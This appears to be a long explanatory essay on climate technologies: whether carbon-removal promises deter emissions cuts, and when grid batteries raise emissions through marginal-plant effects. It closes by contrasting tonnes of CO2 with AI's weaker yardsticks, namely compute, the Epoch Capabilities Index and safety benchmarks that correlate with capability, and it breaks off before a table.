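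He converts the totals from tonnes to degrees by multiplying them by the warming that each tonne causes. The central estimate, about 0.45 degrees per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, gives 0.6 to 0.9 degrees of extra warming. The top of the range he uses, about 0.7 degrees per trillion tonnes, gives 0.9 to 1.4 degrees. The bottom of that range would give only 0.3 to 0.4 degrees.

Nils Markusson and colleagues write in *Beyond ‘doing both’* that deterrence "could be causing" an overshoot of the 1.5-degree limit by 0.3 to 1.5 degrees. They cite McLaren and a 2021 modelling study by Neil Grant and colleagues. The lower figure matches Grant's result, and the upper one is slightly above McLaren's maximum of 1.4 degrees.

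Neither study observed anybody delaying a cut. McLaren describes his total for "carbon at risk" as a plausible worst case. He deliberately leaves out ways removal might encourage cuts, such as air-capture research making chimney capture cheaper. Estimating the expected amount, rather than the worst case, would also require the probability that removal fails and the share of expensive cuts that people would actually abandon, and nobody has measured either.

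### Hedging against removal that never arrives

Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, asked how much a sensible planner should cut emissions now if carbon removal might fail. They used a model of the world's energy system that finds the cheapest way to meet a temperature target. Such models are usually run as if future removal were certain, so the plans they produce postpone expensive cuts.

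In the model, if carbon removal is certain to work, the world can emit about 29 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030 and still meet a 1.75 degree target. Without any removal, emissions have to fall to about 12 billion tonnes. When Grant and colleagues gave removal a 20 percent chance of failing, with the outcome known only after 2030, the best level for 2030 was again about 12 billion tonnes, so this risk justified almost the same early cuts as having no removal at all.

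Even a small risk that carbon removal will fail can make it cheaper to cut emissions now. Suppose, using invented prices, that cutting a tonne now costs 100 dollars and removing it later would cost 50, but if removal fails, the only option left is a rushed cut at 400 dollars. With a 20 percent chance of failure, waiting costs 120 dollars on average. Waiting is cheaper only if the risk is below about 14 percent. In the 1.75-degree scenarios, after a decade of slow cuts and failed removal, the model can no longer meet the target at any price. A 2-degree target can still be met if removal fails, though at a high cost, and the extra cut in 2030 can be as small as 3 billion tonnes.

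The figure of 0.3 degrees comes from a scenario in which planners expect every decade that large-scale carbon removal will arrive in the next one, and it never does. Cumulative emissions end up more than 400 billion tonnes over the limit for 1.75 degrees.

Hedging is expensive, though. Without removal, the cost of cutting emissions peaks at 5 to 6 percent of world GDP in the mid-2030s, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the burden could fall on poorer households. Their result is also about what a planner should do. It takes experiments to learn whether the prospect of removal makes real people less willing to cut emissions.

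### What people do when they hear about removal

Sol Hart, Kaitlin Raimi and their colleagues have tested more than once whether learning about carbon removal weakens support for emissions cuts. In an online experiment they reported in 2017, some of the 984 US adults taking part read about carbon removal. Those who read about removal in general, air capture, or burning plants for energy and capturing the carbon dioxide saw climate change as less of a threat, which was associated with less support for policies to cut emissions. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about reforestation did not reduce the perceived threat, and it increased conservatives' support for cuts.

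This is indirect evidence for deterrence. The researchers chose at random what people read, but not how threatened they felt, so the link between feeling less threatened and supporting fewer cuts is a correlation. In some groups, the information also directly increased support for cuts, which offset part of the loss.

The team's later study, *Moral hazard or not?* (2022), reports two more US experiments, which also varied whether people read about the effects of climate change. The Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022) describes the effects as very small or null, depending on the design. Hart concluded that communicators should not worry much about discussing carbon dioxide removal.

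The largest test looked at behaviour instead of opinions. Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, placed advertisements for an American environmental group on Facebook. Their three experiments reached about 340,000 people, and two of them covered carbon removal. In one of those, about 91,000 users saw an invitation to sign up for the group's newsletter. Some advertisements only mentioned cutting emissions. Others described removal, and either warned people not to let it distract them from cuts or presented it as a way to avoid them. (The experiment also tested messages about reflecting sunlight.)

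| Message | Liberals who signed up | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Removal as a distraction from cuts | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Removal instead of cuts | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |

Mentioning carbon removal lowered sign-ups by more than a third among liberals and by more than half among moderates. The fall among conservatives was not statistically significant. When the researchers instead asked roughly 82,000 people to "like" the group's page, presenting removal as an alternative to emissions cuts reduced likes among liberals and conservatives, but neither message about removal had a clear effect on moderates.

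Merk and Wagner think the results overall give little support to deterrence or its opposite. The drop in sign-ups is large but hard to interpret. The advertisement offering removal instead of cuts asked people to support work on removal, which they may have found less appealing. If removal had drawn people away from cuts, Merk and Wagner would have expected this advertisement to do better than the standard one.

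Some evidence points the other way. In an earlier experiment with about 650 people, Merk and other colleagues found that learning about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, made people more willing to act on emissions. The researchers suspected that the idea frightened participants. Learning about planting trees or filtering carbon dioxide from the air may not have the same effect.

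How a technology is described also seems to matter little. In *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture*, Sloot and Bostrom (2024) described air capture to 2,891 US participants in different ways, for example as essential or as dependent on how far emissions fall. The wording only weakly affected support. People who worried more about the climate were more supportive of air capture, but also more likely to expect it to prolong fossil fuel use.

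These experiments suggest that hearing about removal has at most a modest effect on the public. They show much less about ministers and executives, who decide whether to close a coal plant. *Carbon removal experts* (Hiar, 2024) reports on a survey in which researchers who study carbon removal expressed concern that it could discourage emissions cuts.

### Company and government plans

Many companies plan to pay others to offset their emissions, or leave that option open. *Understanding the Use of Carbon Credits by Companies* cites an analysis of 482 large companies with climate pledges. Of these, 216 intended to offset emissions with carbon credits, only 36 ruled it out, and 230 were unclear.

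However, companies that buy more carbon credits do not seem to cut their emissions more slowly. *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies* (Stolz and Probst, 2025) studied 89 multinational airlines, carmakers, and oil and gas companies, which together used about a quarter of all voluntary credits in 2022. It found no significant link between the number of credits a company used and either its past emissions cuts or the ambition of its targets.

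One likely reason is that most companies spend very little on credits. Even the five largest buyers spent, on average, the equivalent of about 1 percent of their capital investment. The exceptions were airlines that bought on a large scale. EasyJet covered 78 percent of its emissions with credits, and Delta covered 44 percent. Stolz and Probst found that credits competed with emissions cuts for money at such companies.

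This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks. The comparison of past emissions covers only 78 companies, so it could miss a moderate effect. Many credits also pay for avoiding emissions elsewhere rather than removing carbon. A company that expects cheap removal in 2045 can also delay its cuts today without buying any credits.

Government plans are even harder to interpret. *The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that national pledges add up to 3.6 billion tonnes of removal a year in 2050, compared with 8.8 billion in ambitious climate scenarios. This gap may not mean that governments rely on removal too little, because those scenarios also assume that emissions before removal fall by 38 percent between 2025 and 2035, and the world is far from on track for that.

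Most governments pledge only a net emissions figure, so researchers have to work out how much of it is removal. Only a few G20 countries have a transparent and credible plan for expanding removal. Air capture and other new methods removed only about 2 million tonnes in 2025. A vague net target could hide a plan to cut emissions less, but it could also reflect poor data on forests, which Lamb and colleagues describe as a serious problem.

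### Why doing both is not a full answer

Supporters of removal reply that the world needs both cuts and removal, and modelled scenarios support this. Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios*, a chapter of the third State of Carbon Dioxide Removal report, asked eight global modelling teams how fast the world could act if every country made the greatest feasible effort. In these scenarios, removal provides about 16 percent of the cumulative effort (range 9 to 20 percent) from 2023 until carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, and emissions cuts provide the rest.

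Even then, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 degrees, and removal helps bring it back to 1.5 by 2100, so giving up on removal to avoid deterrence would mean giving up on that target. But removal works much less well as a replacement for early cuts. If the greatest effort starts ten years later, peak warming is about 0.15 degrees higher, and the world has to remove over 150 billion tonnes more by 2100.

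Markusson and colleagues agree that removal is necessary, but they object to saying "do both" without specifying how much of each. The phrase could describe a plan in which removal is 16 percent of the effort or one in which it is 60 percent. They want governments, companies and researchers to state how much emissions cuts and removal will each contribute, when emissions will fall, and which remaining emissions removal will offset. Those remaining emissions should come from essential activities, not from whatever is expensive or politically difficult to cut.

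They acknowledge that careful wording alone will not prevent deterrence. The survey experiments also give little reason to expect it to help much, since different descriptions of removal hardly changed public opinion. Stating a number helps more, because people can check it later.

### Separate targets

Markusson and colleagues therefore support separate targets for cuts and removals. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and promises net emissions of 20 million. It could cut emissions to 20 million, or cut them to 60 million and remove 40 million. If the removal fails, the second plan leaves net emissions at 60 million instead of 20 million. With separate targets of at most 30 million tonnes emitted and at least 10 million removed, failed removal would leave net emissions at 30 million.

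Economists usually prefer a single carbon price for emissions cuts and carbon removal, because it lets companies choose whichever is cheaper. *Separating CO2 emission from removal targets comes with limited cost impacts* (Merfort, Strefler and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of setting separate targets instead. In its model, the world reaches net zero in 2050 with 2 to 12 billion tonnes of remaining emissions a year, offset by the same amount of removal. The cheapest combination has 7 billion tonnes of each.

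Governments are unlikely to guess that number correctly, but Merfort and colleagues found that the efficiency losses from missing it were moderate. The carbon price is more sensitive to the amount of removal. It reaches 610 dollars a tonne (in 2005 dollars) with 2 billion tonnes of removal, compared with 120 dollars with 12 billion. In return for the higher price, the low-removal path emits 538 billion tonnes between 2020 and 2050 instead of 680 billion, although both paths reach net zero in the same year.

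The model assumes perfect foresight, so nobody in it can be misled by a promise. It can be used to estimate the cost of separate targets, but not to test whether they would prevent deterrence. A government that adopts two targets could also miss both of them.

### Telling deterrence from ordinary delay

Governments delayed emissions cuts long before carbon removal became prominent. A country with powerful oil companies may cut slowly and also talk a lot about removal, without the talk causing the delay. If its government couldn't use removal as an excuse, it might use another. Markusson and colleagues accept that offsets and other promised technologies can also deter cuts.

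To isolate the effect of expected carbon removal on emissions cuts, researchers would need expectations to change for a reason unrelated to anyone's wish to delay those cuts. For example, a court might rule that removals no longer count towards one country's target, while similar countries keep the old rule. If the first country then made deeper cuts than the others, the expectation of removal had probably been delaying them. If nothing changed, the delay probably had other causes.

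Official records could also help. A record of a government citing future removal as its reason for dropping a planned cut is stronger evidence than a strategy that contains both a slow cut and a removal pledge, especially if the government had already budgeted for the cut. For the coal plants, researchers could compare approval rates with those for similar proposals in places that had no "capture ready" condition. If authorities approved those just as often, the promise of capture made little difference.

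Delta and easyJet ended their large offsetting programmes in 2022. If they then invested more in cutting their own emissions than similar airlines did, buying offsets had probably displaced some of that investment. This comparison would be imperfect because both airlines chose when to stop, and may have done so because they already had other plans for the money.

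## When a grid battery raises emissions

Unlike a promise of carbon capture, which can raise emissions before anyone builds anything, a grid battery affects emissions mainly when it charges or discharges. Researchers can estimate the effect from the power plants that change their output in response.

### How a battery earns money

A battery's owner buys power when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. Suppose the battery has a round-trip efficiency of 85 percent, so the owner has to buy about 1.18 megawatt-hours to deliver one. If power costs 20 dollars per megawatt-hour at noon and 60 in the evening, the owner spends about 23.50 dollars and earns 60.

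Batteries can also earn money as reserves, standing ready to correct sudden imbalances on the grid. Robertson, Mirzapour and Palmer (2025) point out in *Charging Up* that a battery selling reserves must keep enough energy in store, so it may have to recharge while power is fairly expensive.

A battery burns no fuel when it charges or discharges, so its operating emissions come from other plants. *On Locational Marginal Emissions in Electricity Markets* (Sun and Cote, 2026) starts with the simplest case, in which the grid operator runs the cheapest plants first and adds more expensive ones until supply meets demand. The last plant added, called the marginal plant, generates more when the battery charges, and whichever plant is marginal a few hours later generates less when the battery discharges. The battery's effect on emissions therefore depends on these marginal plants, not on the grid's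 average emissions. When power lines are full, the plants that respond may differ by location.

### Three trades

The effect on emissions is

change per megawatt-hour delivered = charging marginal emissions / round-trip efficiency − discharging marginal emissions

The first term is divided by the efficiency because the battery takes in more energy than it delivers. These are the results at 85 percent efficiency, if coal plants emit 1.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and gas plants 0.4:

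| Battery charges on | Battery replaces | Calculation | Change in tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | Gas | 1.0 / 0.85 − 0.4 | +0.78 |
| Gas | Gas | 0.4 / 0.85 − 0.4 | +0.07 |
| Solar power that would have been wasted | Gas | 0 / 0.85 − 0.4 | −0.40 |

A better battery would not fix the coal trade. Even with no losses, it would add 0.6 tonnes.

Real batteries make a mixture of these trades. If a battery replaces gas power and charges on a mix of gas and solar power that would otherwise be wasted, the solar share has to reach about 15 percent before the battery stops adding to emissions. If it charges on coal instead of gas, the solar share has to reach about 66 percent. Hittinger (2018), in *What happens to electricity system emissions when we add energy storage?*, gives a rough figure of only 5 percent for California, New York and New England, which have little coal. A figure below 15 percent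 makes sense if the gas plants that run at the evening peak are less efficient than those that run at other times.

### Charging from a wind farm

Connecting the battery to a wind farm does not make the charging clean if the grid would have used the wind power anyway. Suppose the farm produces 100 megawatt-hours at night, when coal is marginal. Selling this power immediately avoids 100 tonnes of coal emissions. If the battery stores it until gas is marginal, 85 megawatt-hours reach the grid and avoid 34 tonnes. The battery has added 66 tonnes, the same as if it had charged on coal.

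Wind and solar farms can't make up the difference by producing more. Scientific American's *Study Indicates Bulk Energy Storage Would Increase Total U.S. Electricity System Emissions* explains that they normally sell all the power they can, because generating more costs almost nothing. They have spare output only when the grid can't take all their power, and this is when a battery can charge without causing emissions.

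A new wind farm combined with storage can still reduce emissions overall, even if the storage itself raises them. Hittinger calculated that a proposed 2.1-gigawatt wind farm with 1.2 gigawatts of storage would achieve 93 percent of the emissions reduction of the wind farm alone.

### American grids around 2010

In a 2015 study of the whole United States, Eric Hittinger and Inês Azevedo used two years of electricity prices from 20 locations to calculate how an owner would run a storage plant to maximize profit. They then estimated which power plants would respond each hour, using marginal emission rates based on plant data from 2009–2011.

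According to *Researchers release findings on energy storage* (2015), a press release from Hittinger's university, RIT, storage added an average of 260 kilograms of carbon dioxide for every megawatt-hour it delivered. It generally charged at night, when coal plants supplied the extra power, and replaced gas power in the afternoon. It also lost about a quarter of the energy.

With Hittinger's figures of 950 kilograms for coal and 500 for gas, a battery that charges on coal power and displaces gas power at 75 percent efficiency would add about 770 kilograms. The average increase is much lower, which suggests that the same fuel was often marginal during both charging and discharging, and that energy losses caused most of the increase.

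Azevedo said that a storage plant run to minimise emissions would lose money. But Hittinger later found that changing the charging schedule could halve storage-related emissions nationwide for about $15 a tonne.

### Batteries at home

Households usually pay fixed tariffs instead of hourly market prices, and fixed tariffs can be an even worse guide to emissions. Babacan, Abdulla and colleagues, in *Unintended Effects of Residential Energy Storage on Emissions*, modelled home batteries in the areas of 16 large American utilities in 2018. Each battery held 10 kilowatt-hours and was 90 percent efficient. They compared three uses: moving a household's consumption to cheaper hours, storing its own solar power, and trading with the grid in both directions.

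When households ran the batteries to minimise their bills, emissions mostly rose in all three cases. The results were most consistent for solar power, where no household that stored its surplus had lower emissions than a similar household that sent it to the grid. As with the wind farm, the solar power would have replaced fossil-fuel power straight away.

Many tariffs keep the same price for several hours while marginal emissions change. A household can then charge at a cleaner time without paying more, but has no reason to do so. Babacan and colleagues found that adding a carbon cost of 46 dollars a tonne mostly moved charging to cleaner hours within these periods. Compared with running the batteries without a carbon cost, this cut household emissions by 0.1 to 5.9 percent, depending on the region and how the battery was used.

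Minimising emissions regardless of the bill was far more expensive. With two-way trading, it cut household emissions by 2.2 to 6.4 percent, but households would have needed 180 to 5,160 dollars a tonne to make up for their lost savings. These figures are consistent with Hittinger's 15 dollars, because Hittinger considered storage plants trading at market prices and stopped after halving the extra emissions, whereas Babacan and colleagues made household batteries cut emissions as much as they could. Moving some charging to cleaner hours costs little, but cutting emissions as far as possible means giving up the most profitable trades.

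### A forecast for Texas

Grids have changed since 2010, so the harm might be temporary. *Carbon dioxide emissions effects of grid-scale electricity storage* (Craig, Jaramillo and Hodge, 2018) tested this for Texas, whose grid has few connections to its neighbours. One model calculated which power plants companies would build up to 2045 if the state had to cut emissions from electricity by 50 or 70 percent by 2050. Another simulated the grid hour by hour, with and without 500 megawatts of storage.

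Storage raised emissions on the 2015 grid but lowered them in 2025, 2035 and 2045 under both targets. The reductions came mainly from gas replacing coal and, to a lesser extent, from the grid wasting less wind and solar power. To enforce the targets, the model added a carbon price, which made coal more expensive to run. If coal costs more than gas, a battery can charge on gas power and replace coal power. At 85 percent efficiency, this cuts emissions by 0.53 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

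The result depended on the carbon price. Craig and colleagues also ran a version in which companies built the same cleaner plants but paid no carbon price when running them. In that version, storage raised emissions through 2035 under both targets. In 2045 it still raised them under the weaker target, but lowered them under the stronger one, where coal had almost disappeared and wind and solar supplied a third of the electricity. Texas has no carbon price, so this version is a better forecast for the real grid than the main result.

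Under the weaker target, closing coal plants early reduced or eliminated the emissions benefit of storage. The closures made the emissions limit easier to meet, so the carbon price fell, and storage then helped the remaining coal plants produce more.

The effect on emissions also depended on how storage earned money. On the 2015 grid, storage that sold reserves raised emissions more than ten times as much as storage that only bought and sold energy. Coal plants had been holding back some capacity as reserves. Once storage provided those reserves instead, the plants could use that capacity to generate more power.

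### Counting the plants that companies build

Craig and colleagues left out how storage changes which plants companies build. In Bistline and Young's model, this investment effect outweighed the effect on existing plants.

If storage leads to even a small increase in renewable investment, that may be enough to offset the emissions storage adds. A review by EPRI, the research institute where Bistline and Young work, cites estimates by Hittinger and others for a storage plant of 25 megawatts and 100 megawatt-hours. Offsetting its emissions would take 0.03 to 4 megawatts of new wind capacity or 0.24 to 17 megawatts of new solar, depending on location and use. Hittinger estimated that 325 megawatts of extra solar would offset the emissions from the 1.3 gigawatts of storage that California requires its utilities to add.

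These must be plants that companies would not have built without the storage. A study of the Californian market by Butters, Dorsey and Gowrisankaran found that batteries slightly reduced the revenue of wind and solar farms, so the extra investment isn't certain. *Does Electricity Storage Innovation Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, a 2016 working paper, concludes that the effect of cheaper storage depends on how strongly both fossil-fuel and renewable generators respond.

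### What Texas batteries did in 2023

By 2023, Texas had enough large batteries for researchers to check the forecasts. *Supercharging Battery Economics, Shrinking Emissions* (Mansfield, Konet and colleagues, 2024) combined the operating records of 65 batteries with estimates of marginal emissions at each battery's location. Together the batteries increased carbon dioxide emissions by 74,737 tonnes, and only five reduced emissions.

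The total in 2022 was 21,293 tonnes, which is tiny compared with the roughly 175 million tons that Craig and colleagues estimated for the Texas grid in 2015. But it covers only 24 batteries. Per megawatt of capacity, emissions rose from about 28 tonnes a year to 32.

Mansfield and colleagues give three reasons why emissions rose. The batteries lost energy. Prices were only weakly correlated with marginal emissions, so cheap power was not reliably clean. And 85 percent of the batteries' revenue came from reserves and similar services, which often made them charge when the marginal plants were dirty.

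The results match the forecast without a carbon price better than the main forecast, although 2023 falls between the years that Craig and colleagues modelled. But Mansfield and colleagues left out new wind and solar farms that the batteries may have encouraged, and any change in how other plants ran because batteries had taken over the reserves. They also have a commercial interest, because their company, Tierra Climate, sells a carbon credit for batteries. Evidence that batteries raise emissions when run only for profit helps make the case for the credit.

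### When coal is cheaper than gas

A grid doesn't always become safer for batteries as it adds renewables, because fuel prices can change which plants respond. *The Unintended Carbon Impacts of Large-Scale Electricity Storage* simulates storage on the Dutch market using data from 2019 and 2022. In 2019, when coal was sometimes more expensive than gas, every type of storage lowered emissions from Dutch power plants. In 2022 the grid had more renewable power, but gas was consistently more expensive than coal. Some types of storage then raised emissions, while others lowered them by using renewable power that would have been wasted. (Dutch power plants are under the EU's emissions cap, so emissions elsewhere may have offset these changes.)

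More efficient storage sometimes raised emissions more. Suppose coal power costs 60 euros per megawatt-hour and gas power 75. At 85 percent efficiency, charging costs about 71 euros per megawatt-hour delivered, so the owner stores coal power and sells it in place of gas power, which adds 0.78 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour delivered. At 75 percent efficiency, charging costs 80 euros, so the owner doesn't trade.

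Hydrogen storage, with an efficiency of only 37.5 percent, cut Dutch emissions the most in 2022. It was profitable only when the difference between buying and selling prices was very large, so it often charged on nuclear power or on renewable power that would otherwise have been wasted.

### Wasted solar power in Texas and California

Texas wasted 9 percent of its solar power and 5 percent of its wind power in 2022, according to figures that Mansfield and colleagues cite. Official projections suggest these shares could reach 19 and 13 percent by 2035, which would give batteries many more chances to charge without causing emissions.

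A battery's location affects how often it can charge from power with low marginal emissions. In a simulation of the Texas grid, Sun and Cote found that marginal emissions were consistently low in the west, where renewable power is plentiful, and varied with the time of day and season in the east, where most of the demand is. One of the batteries with the best record in 2022 was at Castle Gap in the west. Batteries near Houston rarely have access to power with low marginal emissions.

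In a more recent test, from October to December 2025, Tierra Climate operated a 100-megawatt battery in Texas mainly to reduce emissions. Latitude Media's *How to use storage to reduce the grid's emissions* (2026) reports that this avoided up to 1,444 tonnes over 90 days, or about 4.8 tonnes per megawatt each month. The figure comes from the company's own case study. The average battery in the 2023 study added about 2.7 tonnes per megawatt each month. If this battery would otherwise have done the same, operating it this way turned an increase into a reduction.

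California is a better place for batteries to cut emissions. It has little coal power, so when batteries there charge on fossil fuels, they usually use gas, which adds much less to emissions than coal. The state's battery capacity passed 10 gigawatts in 2024, far more than the market for reserves could use, according to Robertson and colleagues. California also pays for capacity that can run for four hours, which Mansfield and colleagues say leads batteries there to buy and sell energy more regularly than in Texas. When a Californian battery charges on surplus solar power and replaces gas in the evening, it makes the third trade in the table.

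But some batteries in California could raise emissions. *Private and External Costs and Benefits of Replacing High-Emitting Peaker Plants* examines a plan to replace the state's 19 dirtiest peak-hour plants with batteries. All 19 replacements would reduce air pollution but increase greenhouse gas emissions, counting those from charging and manufacturing the batteries. The batteries would rarely store energy for later sale and earn most of their revenue by keeping the grid's frequency stable.

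A fall in gas use or wasted solar power in either state would not by itself show that batteries had cut emissions, because demand, weather and the number of solar farms also affect both. Researchers need to compare the grid's emissions with what they would have been without the batteries, as the simulations do.

### Carbon prices

A carbon price makes a dirty trade less profitable in proportion to the emissions it adds. In the example with coal at 60 euros and gas at 75, the more efficient battery earns about 4.40 euros per megawatt-hour and adds 0.78 tonnes of emissions. A carbon price of 6 euros a tonne would turn that profit into a loss.

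Trades that add only a little carbon are harder to stop with a carbon price. If a gas-to-gas trade earns 10 euros and adds 0.07 tonnes, it remains profitable until the carbon price reaches about 140 euros. This helps explain the very high carbon prices that *The Unintended Carbon Impacts of Large-Scale Electricity Storage* reports. For a battery with no losses, ruling out every trade that could add emissions would take a price of at least 380 euros a tonne in 2019 and 3,902 in 2022. Much lower prices prevented most of the harm. In 2022, a price somewhat above the EU's average of 81 euros made a large difference.

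The benefit also depends on the local power plants. *The role of energy storage in deep decarbonization of electricity production* estimates that a high enough carbon tax would have cut Texan power emissions by 24 percent in 2012, with no new renewables or storage, because gas plants would have run before coal plants. In California, where the fossil-fuel plants had similar emissions to one another, the cut would have been only 0.2 percent. A carbon price can therefore do much more in Texas than in California to prevent battery trades that raise emissions.

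The Environmental Defense Fund's *Without the right policies, energy storage could increase emissions* (2019) recommends carbon pricing and electricity tariffs that vary with grid conditions. These tariffs would also apply to home batteries, whose owners often have no reason to charge them at cleaner hours.

### Software that follows marginal emissions

Where there is no carbon price, a battery's software can use an assumed one. It forecasts the power price and marginal emissions for each hour, multiplies the emissions by the assumed carbon price, and adds the result to the power price. The battery then charges when the total is low and discharges when it is high.

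*Emission-Aware Operation of Electrical Energy Storage Systems* (Yao, Farrokhabadi and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach with data from Ontario. It estimates that marginal emissions there rise to about 0.27 tonnes per megawatt-hour at moderate demand and fall to 0.13 at fairly high demand, when gas plants have less spare capacity. At the highest demand, they jump to about 0.37 because Ontario then relies on imported power. A battery that follows only prices may therefore discharge at the wrong time. In one simulated morning, the price hardly changed, so the battery did nothing while marginal emissions were high.

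California already sends storage operators a signal about grid emissions, and EDF says the signal has improved the performance of batteries in the state's incentive programme. WattTime's *Tesla Powerwall home energy storage* argues that without such a signal, storage is not guaranteed to cut emissions. WattTime is a non-profit that supplies these signals, and it has also measured the effect of an Amazon-backed battery in California.

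The cost seems modest. Mansfield and colleagues estimated that paying the owners of the Texas batteries 100 dollars a tonne in 2023 would have avoided 86,442 tonnes of emissions, more than the batteries added that year. The owners would have lost about 0.14 dollars per kilowatt a month in other revenue, less than 1 percent of the total, or about 44 dollars per tonne avoided. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a model that assumes perfect forecasts of prices and emissions, with the result scaled down to allow for real forecasting.

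Someone still has to pay the owners or require them to use the software. Tierra Climate wants companies to pay by buying carbon credits. An industry group it leads has proposed rules under which a battery earns credits for the difference between the emissions it causes and those it would have caused if run only for profit. A battery that would have added 7 tonnes and now adds 2 would earn credits for 5 tonnes, even though it still raises emissions.

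## Why emissions give energy a yardstick that AI research lacks

The proposed battery credit is based on subtracting 2 tonnes from 7 tonnes, which leaves 5. The result is meaningful because of several properties of carbon dioxide, and no measure in AI research has all of them.

### What makes a tonne useful

Carbon dioxide is a physical substance, so people can measure it. A power company can put a sensor in the chimney or calculate emissions from the fuel it burns, since each tonne of carbon burned produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Two people who check the same coal plant should get nearly the same answer.

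Tonnes of emissions can also be added together. *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (Avila, He and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta, uses this to test accounting methods. However a method divides a grid's emissions among its users, the shares should add up to what the power plants emitted.

A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm to the climate wherever it is emitted, because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and much of it stays there for centuries. A cut in Texas can therefore make up for an increase in Poland. Soot is different because it mostly harms people who live nearby. Methane has to be converted, and a tonne of it counts as roughly 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century but about 80 over 20 years.

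Governments can also put a price on a tonne of emissions, which lets economists compare climate damage with other costs and benefits, such as the value of a driver's extra trips.

These properties turn many disputes about grey technologies into disputes about numbers. For example, the IEA disagrees with Almutairi and Pierru about oil recovery largely because they assume different displacement rates, and better data on oil producers could narrow the disagreement.

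Some disputes remain even when everyone accepts the numbers. Replacing California's 19 dirtiest peak-hour plants with batteries would reduce air pollution but increase greenhouse gas emissions, and measuring those emissions in tonnes doesn't determine the value of cleaner air. Judgments of the shale gas boom also depend on how much weight people give to future wellbeing.

### Tonnes reported and tonnes caused

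Counting tonnes of carbon dioxide is easier than working out what caused them. Avila and colleagues illustrate this with a small imaginary grid. A data centre uses 45 megawatts, 30 from a fossil-fuel plant and 15 from a carbon-free plant. The carbon-free plant is cheaper and has spare capacity, but the power line between it and the data centre is full. The grid emits 27 tonnes an hour, an average of 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

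Suppose the data centre uses one more megawatt-hour. To avoid overloading the line, the fossil-fuel plant has to produce two more megawatt-hours and the carbon-free plant one less. Emissions rise by 1.8 tonnes, three times the average rate. Someone could measure the 27 tonnes at the chimney, but the 1.8 tonnes is the difference between the grid with the extra demand and the grid without it, and only one of these exists at any time.

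Companies usually report average rates. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for voluntary reporting, classifies emissions from purchased electricity as Scope 2. WattTime's *Measuring the Carbon Impact of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2025) examines what would happen if a company ran a battery to lower its Scope 2 figure hour by hour.

This can go wrong, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose the average emissions rate is 0.10 tonnes per megawatt-hour at noon, when solar farms are producing, and 0.30 in the evening. Gas plants that emit 0.40 tonnes per megawatt-hour supply any extra power at both times. A battery with 85 percent efficiency charges at noon and discharges in the evening. For each megawatt-hour it delivers, the company's reported emissions fall by 0.18 tonnes, while real emissions rise by 0.07 tonnes.

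WattTime studied an Amazon-backed battery in California that had avoided substantial carbon dioxide emissions when run to maximise revenue. If the operator had also considered marginal emissions, the battery could have avoided 30 percent more while giving up 4 percent of its maximum revenue, at a cost of 68 dollars a tonne. Running it to minimise the hourly Scope 2 figure would have cost 657 dollars for each tonne removed from the company's accounts and added an estimated 3,509 tonnes to the atmosphere.

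The 3,509 tonnes are an estimate from a model, and WattTime supplies the kind of emissions data it wants operators to use. A different model of the Californian grid could give a different number. But it would be an estimate of the same quantity, and anyone could compare both estimates with the company's reported figure because all three are in tonnes.

### What AI has in place of tonnes

The closest thing AI has to a tonne is computing power. Developers can count the arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, add up the operations of several models, and buy more at a known price. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, estimated training compute for language models as

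operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Among models that had only learned to predict text, ranking by compute gave nearly the same order as ranking by capability, with a correlation of 96.5 percent.

However, the same amount of computing can cause different amounts of harm. A developer can use it to train a model that forecasts the weather or one that finds security holes. A tax on computing would be the same for both models, just as a flat tax on electricity is the same for coal and wind power.

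Capability itself has rough scales. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model's capability C to its expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals D should score 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates capability, D and α together from the available scores, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

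The index's zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scored 165 would not be 10 percent more capable than GPT-5. An earlier version gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. The distances between scores are also uncertain. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that they depend on the shape of the curve in the formula, and that other curves could fit the scores just as well. A gain from 140 to 150 raises the expected score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI from 25 to 72 percent, but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, a machine-learning test of the same difficulty.

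The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them, but even the order can depend on which skill is tested. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore uses four scales instead of one.

Even a perfect capability scale would not measure harm. It would be more like horsepower, which gives some idea of how much fuel a car may burn but not of where people drive it. Researchers would also need a measure of harm to settle disputes about AI research the way measuring tonnes of emissions can settle disputes about engines.

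### Safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks are an obvious candidate for a yardstick. Ren and colleagues checked whether these benchmarks measure something other than capability. They calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 ordinary benchmarks, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. This method needs only rankings, so it avoids the problem of uncertain distances between scores.

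In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model. A correlation near 100 percent means more capable models almost always did better, and a negative correlation means they tended to do worse.

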